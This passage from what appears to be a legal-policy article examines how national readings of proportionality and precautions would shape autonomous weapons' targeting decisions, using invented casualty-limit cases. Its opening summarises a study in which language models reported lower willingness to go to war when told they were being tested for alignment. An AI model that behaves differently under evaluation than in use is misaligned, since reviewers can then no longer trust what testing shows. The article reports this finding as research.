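Researchers have also begun to study how language models weigh civilian harm. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 20 models rated how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios combined high or low values for the chance of success, public support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model rated every scenario ten times, then ten more times with an added sentence stating that it was being tested for alignment with human values.

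The added sentence cut average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, while civilian victims had the largest influence on 12 with it. Chupilkin attributes this shift mainly to a weaker influence of success and public support, since the weight on civilian victims did not clearly increase across the models as a whole.

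The experiment concerned the decision to go to war, which a different body of law governs, so it does not show how the models would judge a single attack. It still reveals a problem for legal reviewers, because a model that weighs gains against civilian harm differently when it has been told about a test may not weigh them in use as it did under review.

Tests that more closely resemble targeting decisions have other gaps. Drinkall's simulations gave each kind of civilian or dual-use target a fixed number of casualties, averaged from three past attacks: 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital. The scores therefore measure which targets the models chose, but not how many deaths they would accept for a given military advantage. Li and colleagues found that advanced models sometimes misjudged proportionality when they had to balance several tactical aims at once. They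 also found that a model's refusal rate for military requests did not predict how well it followed the law when it answered.

None of these three studies asked a model how much civilian harm a particular target would justify, which is the question the experts had to answer. A model could probably answer more consistently than a group of officers, especially if its makers removed the randomness from its output, but consistency would not show that its value of *k* was right.

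### Individuals, states and a fixed setting

The experiments suggest, but do not establish, that individuals disagree about "excessive" more than states do. Neither the academics nor the officers converged among themselves, which points to wide personal differences. Americans also differed from others, which shows that nationality matters too. The officers came from only two countries and did not speak for their governments. The official texts do not settle the question either, because no state has published a value of *k* and the manuals hardly go beyond easy examples.

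A fixed setting would affect the two kinds of disagreement differently. Suppose State A's five officers would accept at most 2, 5, 8, 15 and 30 civilian deaths for a certain target, and State B's five officers would accept at most 1, 3, 4, 7 and 10. Each state gives its weapons the middle value, which is 8 for A and 4 for B.

| Expected deaths | Officers of A who would attack | Officers of B who would attack | Weapon of A | Weapon of B |
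|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | Strikes | Strikes |
| 6 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | Strikes | Holds fire |
| 12 | 2 of 5 | None | Holds fire | Holds fire |

At six expected deaths, the two groups of officers behave almost alike, but A's weapons always strike and B's never do. The setting has removed the disagreement within each state and turned a modest difference between the states into a complete one. It has also removed the extremes, so A's weapons will never strike this target when 30 deaths are expected, although one of its officers would. But if A's limit of 8 is too high, all its weapons will make the same mistake, with no cautious officer to refuse the strike.

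The limit depends on who sets it. If State A asked only its most cautious officer, its limit would be 2, and its weapons would be more restrained than State B's. An observer might attribute this difference to two national readings of the law when it came from one person's judgement. A state could instead let each commander set the limit for each mission, but the limits would then vary with the commanders' personal judgements.

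A setting would also replace a judgement that commanders now make case by case with a number stored in a file. The experts in Quebec noted that technologically advanced armed forces already document most of their targeting decisions. Some wanted states to publish these records after a war to show how seriously they had applied the law, while others thought the records should stay secret because future enemies could exploit them. A fixed limit strengthens this concern, because an enemy who learned that a weapon would accept four expected deaths for a rocket launcher could protect the launcher by keeping a few more than four civilians beside it.

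## Precautions before and during an attack

A strike can be within the limit on civilian harm and still be unlawful. Suppose a weapon's limit for attacking a rocket launcher is four civilian deaths and its estimate for the strike is two. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the attacker must still consider whether using a smaller warhead or waiting ten minutes would reduce the expected deaths to zero.

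Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to verify the target, choose means that reduce civilian harm, prefer the less harmful of two equivalent targets, warn civilians, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. How much attackers must do under each duty depends largely on what is "feasible", a word that states define almost identically but apply differently.

### What "feasible" means

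The usual definition of a feasible precaution comes from the CCW's protocols on mines and incendiary weapons. A precaution is feasible if it is "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The ICRC and the US manual use this definition, and the United Kingdom, Germany and Canada repeated it in their declarations on AP I. Israel, the United States and the United Kingdom have all joined the amended mines protocol, so they accept the definition for mines, the crudest autonomous weapons.

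States disagree about how much weight to give military considerations. The US manual's factors for judging whether a precaution is feasible include its effect on the mission, the risk to the attacking force, the likely benefit to civilians, and the time, resources or money required. A commander may find a precaution infeasible because it would increase the risk to the mission or the troops. The British manual also lists the risk to troops, along with factors such as the urgency of the target and the accuracy of the available weapons.

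Israel's Supreme Court held in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings that soldiers should, where they can, arrest a civilian who is taking part in hostilities rather than kill that person. They need not try if the arrest would put their own lives at too great a risk. The ICRC's 1987 commentary accepts military reasons less readily. Some delegations wanted "feasible" to include everything relevant to the success of military operations, and the commentary criticizes this reading because attackers could then use success as an excuse to neglect civilians.

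When an autonomous weapon attacks alone, there is little risk to troops, but the mission and the cost still matter. An American commander might refuse to let a drone circle for another half hour because it would then lack the fuel to reach a second target. The manual's list supports that decision, while the ICRC would probably give more weight to what the drone could learn in that half hour about the people near the first target.

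### Verifying the target

AP I requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is a military objective, but the US manual's subsection on this duty, added in July 2023, refers to "feasible precautions". According to the Pentagon's announcement, which the Lieber Institute published, the subsection gives examples of common measures. The American wording is perhaps slightly less demanding, but the manual's presumption of civilian status makes it hard to justify skipping a quick and easy check.

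Under the ICRC's stricter 1987 commentary, even slight doubt should lead commanders to seek more information and, if necessary, order further reconnaissance. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing called the duty "high but not absolute". AP I's wording binds the United Kingdom and Germany. Israel's Supreme Court has required thorough verification before strikes on civilians suspected of fighting.

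An autonomous weapon needs good sensors and enough time to use them. In the earlier example of software searching a town for rocket launchers, only about 16 per cent of its flags were correct. If the weapon checked a flagged object again and its errors were independent, a second flag would raise the probability that the object was a launcher to about 78 per cent, and a third would raise it to about 99 per cent.

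Errors in repeated observations are rarely independent. A lorry carrying pipes may look like a launcher every time the same camera films it, so checking with radar could help more than another ten minutes of video. A state that takes "everything feasible" literally would require its weapon to use every suitable sensor and to circle while it had fuel to spare. A state that gives more weight to the mission could let its weapon strike as soon as its confidence passed the threshold.

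### Choosing the weapon and the method

Attackers must also choose weapons and tactics that minimize incidental harm. This applies to warhead size, fuse, direction of attack and time of day. Attackers have no general duty to use guided weapons, but the HPCR Manual notes that they sometimes cannot meet their obligations without them.

A state can program an autonomous weapon to represent the importance of a mission as a minimum chance of success. Suppose a large warhead has a 95 per cent chance of destroying a launcher and would kill an average of 0.8 civilians, while a small one has a 70 per cent chance and would kill an average of 0.2. If the state requires a 90 per cent chance, the weapon rules out the small warhead and uses the large one.

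A third option is to fire one small warhead and send another only if the first fails. The chance of success is 91 per cent, and the expected number of deaths is 0.2 + (0.3 × 0.2) = 0.26. This is the best option for civilians, but the force needs a second munition and time to see whether the first one worked. The US manual allows commanders to consider the cost of that munition. The British manual refers to the weapons available, so a shortage would matter, but price alone is a weaker reason for rejecting this option.

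### Choosing between equivalent targets

An army that wants to stop trains can often bomb either a bridge in a town or a stretch of track in open country. If both attacks offer a similar military advantage, AP I requires the army to choose the one likely to endanger civilians less. This rule binds the United Kingdom and Germany by treaty, and the ICRC's 2005 study treats it as customary law that binds all states.

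In 1991 the US Army took the view, contrary to the ICRC's, that the rule was not customary law and that attackers could follow it subject to the needs of the mission and acceptable risk. Israel is not a party to AP I, so the rule binds Israel only if it is customary law, as the ICRC holds.

A munition that attacks the first object matching its target profile does not compare targets by expected harm. To apply the rule, it would have to search the whole area before striking and then rank the targets it found. That takes fuel, and the best target may drive away in the meantime. Planners could get much the same result by excluding the town from the search area. A state that shared the 1991 American view could let the weapon attack the first lawful target, even if another target a kilometre further on was safer to strike.

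### Warning civilians

Attackers must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. According to the ICRC's 2005 study, they need not warn when surprise is essential to the operation or to the safety of their forces. The British and American manuals also accept surprise as a reason not to warn. If no soldiers are at risk, an attacker can justify withholding a warning only by the needs of the operation.

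Israel has the most developed practice of warning civilians before an attack. Its forces have telephoned residents, sent text messages and dropped leaflets. They have also fired small munitions at a building's roof shortly before destroying the building, a method known as "roof knocking". A UN fact-finding mission concluded in 2009 that roof knocking was not an effective warning and was itself a form of attack.

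Users cannot phone the people near a target that the weapon has not yet found. They can warn a whole district before launch, but a general warning gives people less idea of where to go, and some will stay, so the weapon should not assume that the district is empty. A slow drone could perhaps warn a driver with a loudspeaker or a shot in front of the vehicle. This might be practical against a parked fuel tanker but not against a launcher about to fire.

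### Cancelling or suspending an attack

Under AP I, attackers must call off or pause an attack once it "becomes apparent" that the target is unlawful or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The ICRC describes this as a duty to do everything feasible to cancel the attack, although the treaty does not use the word "feasible" here. The United Kingdom declared on ratification that the duty applies only to people with "the authority and practical possibility" to stop the attack.

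The British declaration limits the duty to stop an attack to people who have the practical possibility of stopping it. This is sensible for a gunner whose shell is already in the air. But if an autonomous weapon has no communications link, the duty could fall on no one. Its sensors might detect a school bus without anyone learning of it. The British reading would then give states an incentive to build weapons that their forces cannot recall, unless another precaution prevented them from using those weapons.

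A communications link must be fast enough for an operator to react in time. In April 1999 a NATO aircraft launched a guided bomb at a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia. A passenger train came into view when the weapons officer probably had less than eight seconds to react, and the bomb hit it. A second bomb also struck the train, and at least ten people died. The committee that reviewed the bombing was divided over whether launching the second bomb had been reckless.

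A drone diving at 50 metres per second travels 150 metres before an operator can turn it away, if sending the video takes half a second, the operator's reaction two seconds and the return signal half a second. With onboard software that reacts in 0.2 seconds, it travels only 10 metres. A state that wants to be able to cancel attacks reliably would therefore provide both an operator's link and automatic conditions for aborting, such as a person entering the blast radius.

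Israel's Harpy drone attacks radars without further instructions, while the later Harop sends video to an operator who can abort its dive. The ICRC wants users to be able to monitor every autonomous weapon, intervene and deactivate it in time. If a weapon does not allow this, the ICRC would require it to have an effective mechanism to destroy or neutralize itself, plus a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its military purpose.

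Similar rules exist for simpler weapons. A 1907 convention required unanchored sea mines to become harmless within an hour of their users losing control of them. Under the amended mines protocol, at least 90 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days. The mines must also have a backup that deactivates them, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. A state could adopt the same kind of measurable standard for drones, though a drone that patrols for a few hours would need a timer set in hours.

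### Whether autonomy can excuse a missing precaution

The ICRC holds that an attacker cannot justify omitting a precaution because its autonomous weapon did not allow it, if the precaution would have been feasible with another weapon or method. If a weapon strikes too fast for anyone to intervene, and a slower one would achieve the same aim with less risk to civilians, the attacker may have to use the slower one.

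The ICRC also holds that technical features such as a self-deactivation mechanism do not by themselves satisfy the duty, although they matter when a commander chooses between weapons. If two autonomous weapons are available and only one allows an operator to intervene quickly, the law may require the commander to use that one.

This position fits the text of Article 57, which makes the choice of means itself a precaution. The amended mines protocol also supports it, since it includes the availability of alternatives among the circumstances that determine what is feasible. Without this reading, an attacker could escape a duty by choosing the least controllable weapon.

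The same text also supports an argument for autonomy. If an autonomous weapon would hit the same target with less civilian harm, the duty to minimize harm may require the attacker to use it. In 2018 the United States told the CCW talks that autonomy could make weapons more accurate, improve awareness of civilians, and reduce the need to fire at once in self-defence. Because a drone has no crew to protect, it can wait to see whether a person is carrying a rifle or a shovel.

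Both arguments apply the same rule, so neither settles the choice in every case. The commander has to compare the harm expected from each available option. The ICRC's argument is strongest when a weapon with an operator would be about as accurate as an autonomous one, and the argument for autonomy is strongest when the alternative is an older, less accurate weapon. Accuracy alone is not enough, because a precise weapon that misidentifies a vehicle is still likely to destroy it.

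### When communications are jammed

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes the link to an operator as the critical weakness of most uncrewed systems today. If jamming cuts the link, most crash or drift off course. War on the Rocks argues that US forces need autonomous weapons because they may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications.

A simple model shows how jamming changes the choice of weapon. Let *h* be the number of deaths expected if nothing changes after launch, and *g* the additional deaths expected from civilians arriving later if nobody stops the attack. Let *a* be the chance that a person or the weapon aborts in time. The expected harm is then:

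*H* = *h* + (1 − *a*)*g*

In this invented attack, there is a 20 per cent chance that two civilians will walk into the blast area, so *g* = 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The missile has a larger warhead than the drones, so *h* is 0.3 for the missile and 0.1 for each drone. A working link gives the operator a 90 per cent chance of aborting in time.

| Weapon | Expected deaths with a radio link | Expected deaths when jammed |
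|---|---|---|
| Missile with an operator | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Autonomous drone that cannot abort | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Autonomous drone that aborts half the time | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Drone controlled by fibre-optic cable | 0.14 | 0.14 |

When its link works, the missile is safer than the autonomous drone that cannot abort, as the ICRC's argument would suggest. The drone that can abort is slightly safer than the missile, even though its software recognizes danger less reliably than a person does. When the link is jammed, each autonomous drone causes less harm than the missile.

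The last row weakens the claim that jamming makes autonomy unavoidable. Russia and Ukraine both use drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot disrupt. If such a drone is available and the target is within the cable's range, the attacker can keep a person in control, but this option does not exist for a target several hundred kilometres away.

The attacker can probably also wait if the jamming is likely to stop within an hour and the launcher is not about to fire. The American list of factors gives a commander more room to refuse to wait, because waiting uses up time and may endanger the mission. Jamming also affects verification, since headquarters can no longer tell the weapon that refugees have entered the area. A weapon without current information should therefore have a smaller search area or a shorter time limit.

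### National policies on human involvement

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force. The directive does not require a person to approve or watch every strike, and it does not prohibit any particular weapon, as Michael Horowitz, then the responsible policy director, told reporters when it appeared, according to Breaking Defense.

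The directive requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a period and area consistent with its users' intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator. When jamming blocks that input, the weapon must stop if it cannot meet these limits, but may carry on while it is still within them. The 2012 version specifically barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from starting to choose their own targets after losing their link. The 2023 version does not repeat this rule, although a weapon designed to switch modes in this way would normally need special approval.

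Three senior officials must give that approval before development and again before fielding. Supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones against equipment such as incoming missiles are exempt. A drone that hunts tanks behind enemy lines would need the review, but the deputy secretary can waive it if the military need is urgent. The reviewers also check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

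The White House ordered the update to the directive in NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that also requires a review every year. It is unclear whether the department met the 90-day deadline, which fell in early September, so the 2023 text is the latest version available for comparison. According to Small Wars Journal, the reviews are meant to ensure that autonomous weapons operate within the chain of command. Horowitz told Breaking Defense that there was "a lot more continuity here than change" in the memorandum.

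Members of Congress have been more cautious. Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned in a letter to the department that adversaries could trigger incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems, and asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the "appropriate levels" standard into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Bill text published by the Office of Senator Coons (2026) calls for "continuous and rigorous human oversight". Read literally, that could rule out weapons that operate without a communications link, though the same sentence would also require the department to maximize its use of autonomy.

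*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes a congressional watchdog's finding that AI weapons and other projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines. The projects surveyed included target recognition.

The November 2024 version of the British Ministry of Defence's rules on AI, JSP 936, calls for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The ministry's wider policy refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". It considers weapons unacceptable if they select and attack targets without such involvement. People can also exercise control by setting the weapon's limits beforehand, so involvement need not mean watching every strike.

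Israel has told the CCW talks that people exercise judgement throughout a weapon's life, including during design, during testing and when a commander decides to use it. In 2022, France, Germany and several other European states proposed outlawing weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. Neither position clearly forbids a weapon that nobody can recall after launch. The ICRC would require such a weapon to deactivate itself, and would allow it only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.

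## The same cases under different national settings

The table compares the readings of each disputed term and includes Australia as a further party to AP I. "None known" means no known published position.

| Disputed term | United States | United Kingdom | Israel | ICRC | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects that only earn money for the war | Lawful targets | Treaty wording, which does not mention revenue | Practice suggests a broad view of targets | Not targets | Targets if they support operations indirectly but effectively |
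| Doubt about a target | Presumes protection unless information indicates otherwise | Presumes civilian status if doubt about a person is "substantial", subject to troop safety | Presumes civilian use if doubt about an object is "significant"; requires thorough checks on people | Wants as much certainty as is reasonably achievable | Gives people the benefit of the doubt |
| Civilian part of a building the enemy uses | Tends to treat the whole building as the target | None known | Appears to have counted it as harm in 2014 | Counts it as harm | None known |
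| Deaths caused indirectly | Excludes "remote" harm | Considers "expected" effects | Counts them if reasonably expected | Counts them if reasonably foreseeable | Considers them in planning; legal weight unclear |
| Involuntary shields | Apparently full weight | Full weight or a discount | Probably full weight | Full weight | None known |
| Voluntary shields | Full, reduced or zero weight, depending on the facts | Unclear | Zero weight | Full weight unless they physically block the attack | None known |
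| Wounded soldiers and military medics | Generally zero weight | No clear position | No clear position | Full weight | Wording broad enough to include them |
| Scope of military advantage | Whole attack | Whole attack | Whole attack | Each strike, in the light of closely related strikes | Whole attack |
| Safety of attacking troops | Part of the advantage | Unclear | Part of the advantage | None known | Part of the advantage |
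| "Excessive" | No figure | No figure | "Significant imbalance", no figure | No figure, but losses should never be "extensive" | No figure |
| Feasible precautions | Cost and risk to the mission can excuse an omission | Urgency and risk to troops matter | Risk to troops matters | Military reasons carry less weight | None known beyond AP I |

Several of the Israeli entries come from *IDF Conduct of Operations during the 2014 Gaza Conflict*, a chapter of the government's report on that war (the IDF is Israel's army). It lists gains that count as military advantage, including taking ground, disrupting the enemy, weakening its forces, and protecting Israel's troops and civilians. The list is close to Keinan's personal account but has the government's authority. The chapter also states that the advantage from attacking certain multi-storey buildings justified the collateral damage to property.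 The army therefore seems to have counted as civilian property the parts of those buildings that the enemy was not using.

The British entry on indirect deaths reflects a 2011 amendment by the UK Ministry of Defence. The 2004 manual had required commanders to consider the "foreseeable effects" of an attack, and the amendment changed this to "expected effects". The ministry may only have meant to match AP I, which also uses "expected", but the change removed the phrase that had put Britain closest to the ICRC's position.

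No state publishes the settings of its autonomous weapons, so the settings and numbers in the four cases below are invented. The weapons have identical sensors, warheads and data, and differ only in the reading of proportionality their makers built in and the number of expected deaths they accept. They have already taken every feasible precaution, so a smaller warhead or a later attack would not help.

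### A tank column in open desert

Twelve tanks are driving towards the front across empty desert. The weapon attacks them under every national setting. Tanks are military by nature, the sensors identify them with near certainty, and destroying them on their way to a battle offers a definite military advantage. Nobody expects civilian harm, so even a weapon that allows for none may strike. The ICRC's proposed restrictions on autonomous weapons would also allow the attack.

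Most current uses of autonomous weapons resemble this case, so weapons with different national settings would probably behave alike in them, apart from technical differences.

If the column included a military ambulance, the different readings would no longer lead to the same result. Suppose the ambulance is carrying six wounded soldiers and two medics, and a strike on the nearest tank would probably kill all eight. Under the American rule that Just Security describes, none of those deaths would generally count toward the weapon's limit. On the ICRC's reading all eight would count, so a weapon with a limit of five would not strike that tank.

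### Tankers carrying oil that pays for the war

Suppose three oil tankers are parked beside a desert road with nobody near them. An armed group will sell the oil to fund its war, but none of it will fuel military vehicles. A weapon programmed with the American reading would be allowed to burn the tankers. One programmed with the ICRC's reading would not, because under that reading a purely financial contribution to a war does not make an object a military objective.

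The other three states are harder to predict. A British weapon would probably hold fire, although the manual reads "military action" broadly enough that one could argue for a strike. An Australian weapon might strike if lawyers decided that the oil supported military operations effectively enough. Israel's past attacks on a financial institution suggest that its weapon would strike too, but they do not establish a general rule.

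Nobody is expected to die in this attack, so a casualty limit makes no difference. Under the ICRC's reading, the weapon holds fire whether the limit is five or 20.

States also disagree about whether the people who handle the oil and the money are lawful targets. According to Schmitt, the United States and Israel consider every member of an organized armed group a lawful target. The ICRC treats members as civilians unless they have a "continuous combat function". If each tanker had a driver who belonged to the group but never fought, American and Israeli weapons would not count harm to the drivers as incidental harm, while a weapon following the ICRC's reading would count all three drivers as civilians.

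A person may count as a member of an armed group without formally joining it. Schmitt's workshop considered an economist who had set up an armed group's financial system but had not joined the group. In its analysis, he was a functional member, much like a finance officer in a regular army, and therefore a lawful target. Under the ICRC's approach, he would be protected unless he took a direct part in the hostilities in some other way.

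### A substation that supplies a city

An enemy headquarters depends on a substation that also powers a hospital and a waterworks. A strike on the substation would be expected to kill two civilian technicians on the site, and the loss of power to cause 12 more deaths weeks later through illness from unsafe water. A weapon that leaves out remote harm counts two deaths, and one that includes it counts 14.

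| Limit on expected deaths | Weapon that counts 2 | Weapon that counts 14 | Same decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Strikes | Holds fire | No |
| 10 | Strikes | Holds fire | No |
| 15 | Strikes | Strikes | Yes |
| 20 | Strikes | Strikes | Yes |

The American reading probably gives two deaths and the ICRC's gives 14. Israel's official position is closer to the ICRC's here. *IDF Conduct of Operations during the 2014 Gaza Conflict* says that indirect effects are often unpredictable, but that the army takes them into account when it can reasonably expect them. Britain would probably also count 14 if its planners expected the later deaths. Australia's doctrine could support either figure.

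The timing of the deaths affects the result. If four of the 12 were hospital patients who would die on the first night, the American count would rise to six, because the US manual includes immediate harm of this kind. Both weapons would then hold fire at a limit of five, and their behaviour would differ only at a limit of ten.

States can agree on these counts without agreeing that a power cut is itself harm. Schmitt's workshop discussed a television station that was a military objective but also broadcast emergency warnings. The attacker had to consider whether people might be hurt because they missed a warning, and whether the warning could reach them another way, but did not have to count the loss of ordinary programmes. Israel likewise excludes "mere inconvenience", such as a temporary interruption of communications.

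### A rocket launcher surrounded by shields

A rocket launcher stands in a street near two passers-by. Fighters have forced ten people to stand around it, and four others have come by choice to protect it. A strike would be expected to kill all 16. For simplicity, the comparison assumes that each weapon has reliable information about who is there willingly, which would be rare in practice.

| Who counts | Total | Limit of 5 | Limit of 10 | Limit of 15 | Limit of 20 |
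|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 16 | Holds fire | Holds fire | Holds fire | Strikes |
| Everyone except the voluntary shields | 12 | Holds fire | Holds fire | Strikes | Strikes |
| Passers-by in full, involuntary shields at half weight | 7 | Holds fire | Strikes | Strikes | Strikes |

The weapons agree at limits of five and 20 and disagree at ten and 15.

The ICRC's reading gives a total of 16, because people standing around a launcher do not physically obstruct an attack from the air. Israel's gives 12 if the four are proven volunteers. The American total could be 12, 16 or something in between. If a commander gave the volunteers half weight, for example, it would be 14, which leads to the same four decisions as 12.

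No state has published a rule that counts involuntary human shields at half weight. The closest support for a total of seven is the British manual's passage on the enemy's wrongdoing, which contains no number.

The total can also depend on how the weapon attacks. In one of Schmitt's exercises, about fifty civilians block all four lanes of a bridge to stop an army from seizing or destroying it. The workshop's analysis found that they were taking a direct part in hostilities under both the American and the ICRC approaches, so their deaths would not count. The ICRC's total could therefore also fall to 12 if the weapon near the launcher were a ground vehicle and the four volunteers physically blocked its path. Most of the workshop's participants would have left voluntary shields out of the total whether or not they physically blocked the weapon.

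### What a fixed limit leaves out

A fixed cut-off simplifies the law, which compares the expected harm with the military advantage. *IDF Conduct of Operations during the 2014 Gaza Conflict* likewise says that excessiveness is not measured in "absolute numbers". Cut-offs are useful here because they isolate the effect of each count, but a lawful setting would have to change with the target.

Allowing the limit to vary could widen the differences between states, because they may value the same launcher differently. Israel holds that its missile defences do not reduce the military value of destroying rockets on the ground. It argues that no defence is infallible, that the enemy keeps looking for ways around it, and that the law should not penalize a state for protecting its people. It also takes into account the high cost of these defences, which divert resources from other uses.

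Suppose a launcher is about to fire 20 rockets at a town whose defences would probably stop 18. Israel's argument supports counting all 20, whereas another state might count only the two likely to get through. If both states allowed one expected civilian death for each rocket they counted, the first would accept up to 20 deaths and the second up to two. If a strike on the launcher were expected to kill 12 civilians, the first state's weapon would fire and the second's would not, even though the states agreed about whose deaths to count.

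### How far apart the weapons would be

Some of these differences are over yes-or-no questions, so changing the casualty limit does not remove them. The tankers are the clearest example. Another is whether a weapon may attack a member of an armed group who does not fight.

The ICRC's proposed restrictions on autonomous weapons create the widest gap, because they would bar these weapons from attacking the substation or the launcher, whatever the limit. The totals of 14 and 16 show how the ICRC's reading of proportionality would work in a weapon that a state used against those targets despite the restrictions.

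The result can also depend on how a weapon's map divides up an area. In another of Schmitt's exercises, an army must pass eight buildings and knows that the enemy has prepared ambushes in three of them, but not which three. If the weapon assesses each building separately, each has a 37.5 per cent (3 ÷ 8) chance of containing an ambush, so a 50 per cent threshold rules out attacking any of them. The workshop's analysis instead treated the eight buildings as one military objective because of their location. A weapon set to do the same could attack all eight, subject to precautions and proportionality.

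The disputes about indirect deaths, shields and wounded soldiers are differences of degree. They change the total, but the decision changes only if the limit falls between the two totals. If one weapon counts *H*₁ deaths, another counts a larger number *H*₂, and both have the limit *L*, they behave differently only when:

*H*₁ ≤ *L* < *H*₂

At the substation, this happens at any limit of at least two but less than 14. For the highest and lowest totals at the launcher, the range is at least seven but less than 16.

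The ratio between two totals gives a rough measure of how much the choice of reading matters. Counting two deaths instead of 14 has the same effect as multiplying the limit by seven. In the launcher case, counting seven instead of 16 is equivalent to multiplying the limit by about 2.3, and leaving out only the voluntary shields is equivalent to raising it by a third. The limits in these examples vary by a factor of four, and the policy limits that armed forces have reportedly used have varied even more.

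At the launcher, every weapon holds fire with a limit of five and strikes with a limit of 20, so the limit matters more than the reading. At the substation the reading matters more, because a weapon that counts only the two technicians strikes under all four limits. If there were no human shields at the launcher and only the two passers-by were in danger, every reading would give the same total.

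A more protective reading does not guarantee a more restrained weapon. A state that counts all 16 people around the launcher but sets its limit at 20 will strike, while one that counts only seven but sets its limit at five will not. Someone who saw only these decisions could easily misjudge which state had the more protective reading.

In these examples, the weapons would behave almost identically where there are no civilians and the targets are plainly military. Some would attack objects that only earn money, and others would not. In towns, differences in how civilian harm is counted could have the same effect as a limit two or three times higher where there are human shields, and several times higher where a strike disrupts power or water. These figures come from invented cases and do not show how often real weapons would behave differently, which would depend mostly on where states chose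 to use them.

### Whether rules of engagement matter more than manuals

One objection is that soldiers follow rules of engagement, which are often stricter than the law. If those rules determine most decisions to strike, differences between national manuals may have little effect on what weapons do.

Israel's account of the 2014 war supports this objection. According to *IDF Conduct of Operations during the 2014 Gaza Conflict*, the army called off some attacks for policy reasons even though it expected them to be proportionate. On 13 July, pilots abandoned an attack on a rocket-launching site after seeing three civilians walking nearby. Every reading and limit in the launcher example would have allowed a strike that endangered only two passers-by. The army's regulations also list power stations among the "sensitive sites" that need special treatment, so an Israeli weapon might spare the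 substation for policy reasons.

In the 1991 Gulf War, the British air commander could veto individual targets, and did so twice because a malfunctioning weapon might have caused severe civilian damage. Allied aircrews attacking targets in populated areas had orders not to release their weapons without positive identification, whatever their governments thought about the legal presumption in cases of doubt. According to Schmitt, Denmark's manual treats efforts to limit harm to the civilian parts of a military objective purely as policy. A Danish weapon could therefore be set to limit that harm even if Danish lawyers did not think the law required it.

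The Israeli examples come from a government defending its own conduct, and they do not show how often pilots went ahead in similar circumstances. But American casualty limits changed greatly while the law stayed the same, and this and the Israeli examples together make it likely that policy often has more influence than manuals on whether forces fire.

Policy can also change quickly. On 7 October 2023, the Israeli army reportedly introduced much looser limits than it had used in its earlier wars in Gaza. When a government relaxes its rules of engagement, its reading of the law becomes the main remaining restraint. National readings may therefore matter most in wars where civilians are in the greatest danger.

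Rules of engagement can narrow the gap between two states only by making the more permissive one stricter. The United States could take oil tankers off its target list as a matter of policy, and its weapon would then treat them as a weapon using the ICRC's reading would. Britain could not use rules of engagement to add tankers to its own list if its lawyers had concluded that they were civilian objects.

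Israel's military lawyers also take part in drafting the army's directives, so their reading of the law helps shape the rules themselves. Planned attacks require a legal opinion that binds the commander, who may not carry out an attack the lawyer has found unlawful but may still refuse one the lawyer has approved.

The strongest reply to the objection is that a casualty limit is meaningless until somebody decides which deaths count. Even a limit of zero does not remove the disagreement. Suppose the only people near a launcher are four proven voluntary human shields. Israel's reading would not count them, so a weapon following it could strike, but the ICRC's reading would count all four and rule out the strike. Or suppose nobody is at the substation, but attacking it would lead to 12 deaths weeks later. A weapon that counts only immediate deaths would strike, while one that also counts later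 deaths would hold fire.

In an autonomous weapon, the limit on civilian deaths may also be easier to change than how the weapon counts them. An officer may be able to lower the limit from 15 to 5 before a mission. But if the harm model covers only the first three days after an attack, the weapon will not count a death in the third week, even if the limit is zero.

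## Coalitions whose weapons follow different rules

When allies fight together, one state's model of civilian harm can shape another state's attacks. British forces may bomb a target that American analysts chose, and rely on an American estimate of how many civilians will die. Military lawyers try to manage this through legal interoperability, which Articles of War's *Legal Interoperability Lessons from the Red Sea* defines as "a mutual understanding and predictable application of relevant laws".

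Many of the differences are between the United States and everyone else. According to Articles of War's *The United States and (Most of) the Rest* (2024), the law is often stricter for NATO allies than for American forces, and the United States and Turkey are the only NATO members that are not party to Additional Protocol I.

### How coalitions manage legal differences today

Governments in a joint operation often set national caveats, which limit what their own forces may do. NATO lists these caveats in a matrix, whether they stem from law or policy. *A Foreign Perspective on Legal Interoperability* says that expecting allies to share one interpretation of international law is as unrealistic as expecting them to buy one brand of ammunition.

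Commanders can also give a mission to a state whose law allows it. For example, they could assign American aircraft to attack a refinery that only earns money. Some treaties limit this. Under the Convention on Cluster Munitions, a party may fight alongside a state that uses these weapons, but may not expressly request their use when the party alone controls the choice of munitions.

Coalitions also agree on common rules of engagement, and each state may add stricter ones. But two allies can accept a rule that allows attacks on "military objectives" and still disagree about whether an oil tanker is one.

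Each state in a coalition usually appoints a "red card holder", an officer who can keep its forces out of an attack that would breach its law or mandate. Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a research project at Utrecht University, describes these officers as a standard part of a state's contribution to a coalition. If one state uses its red card, another ally may still attack the target.

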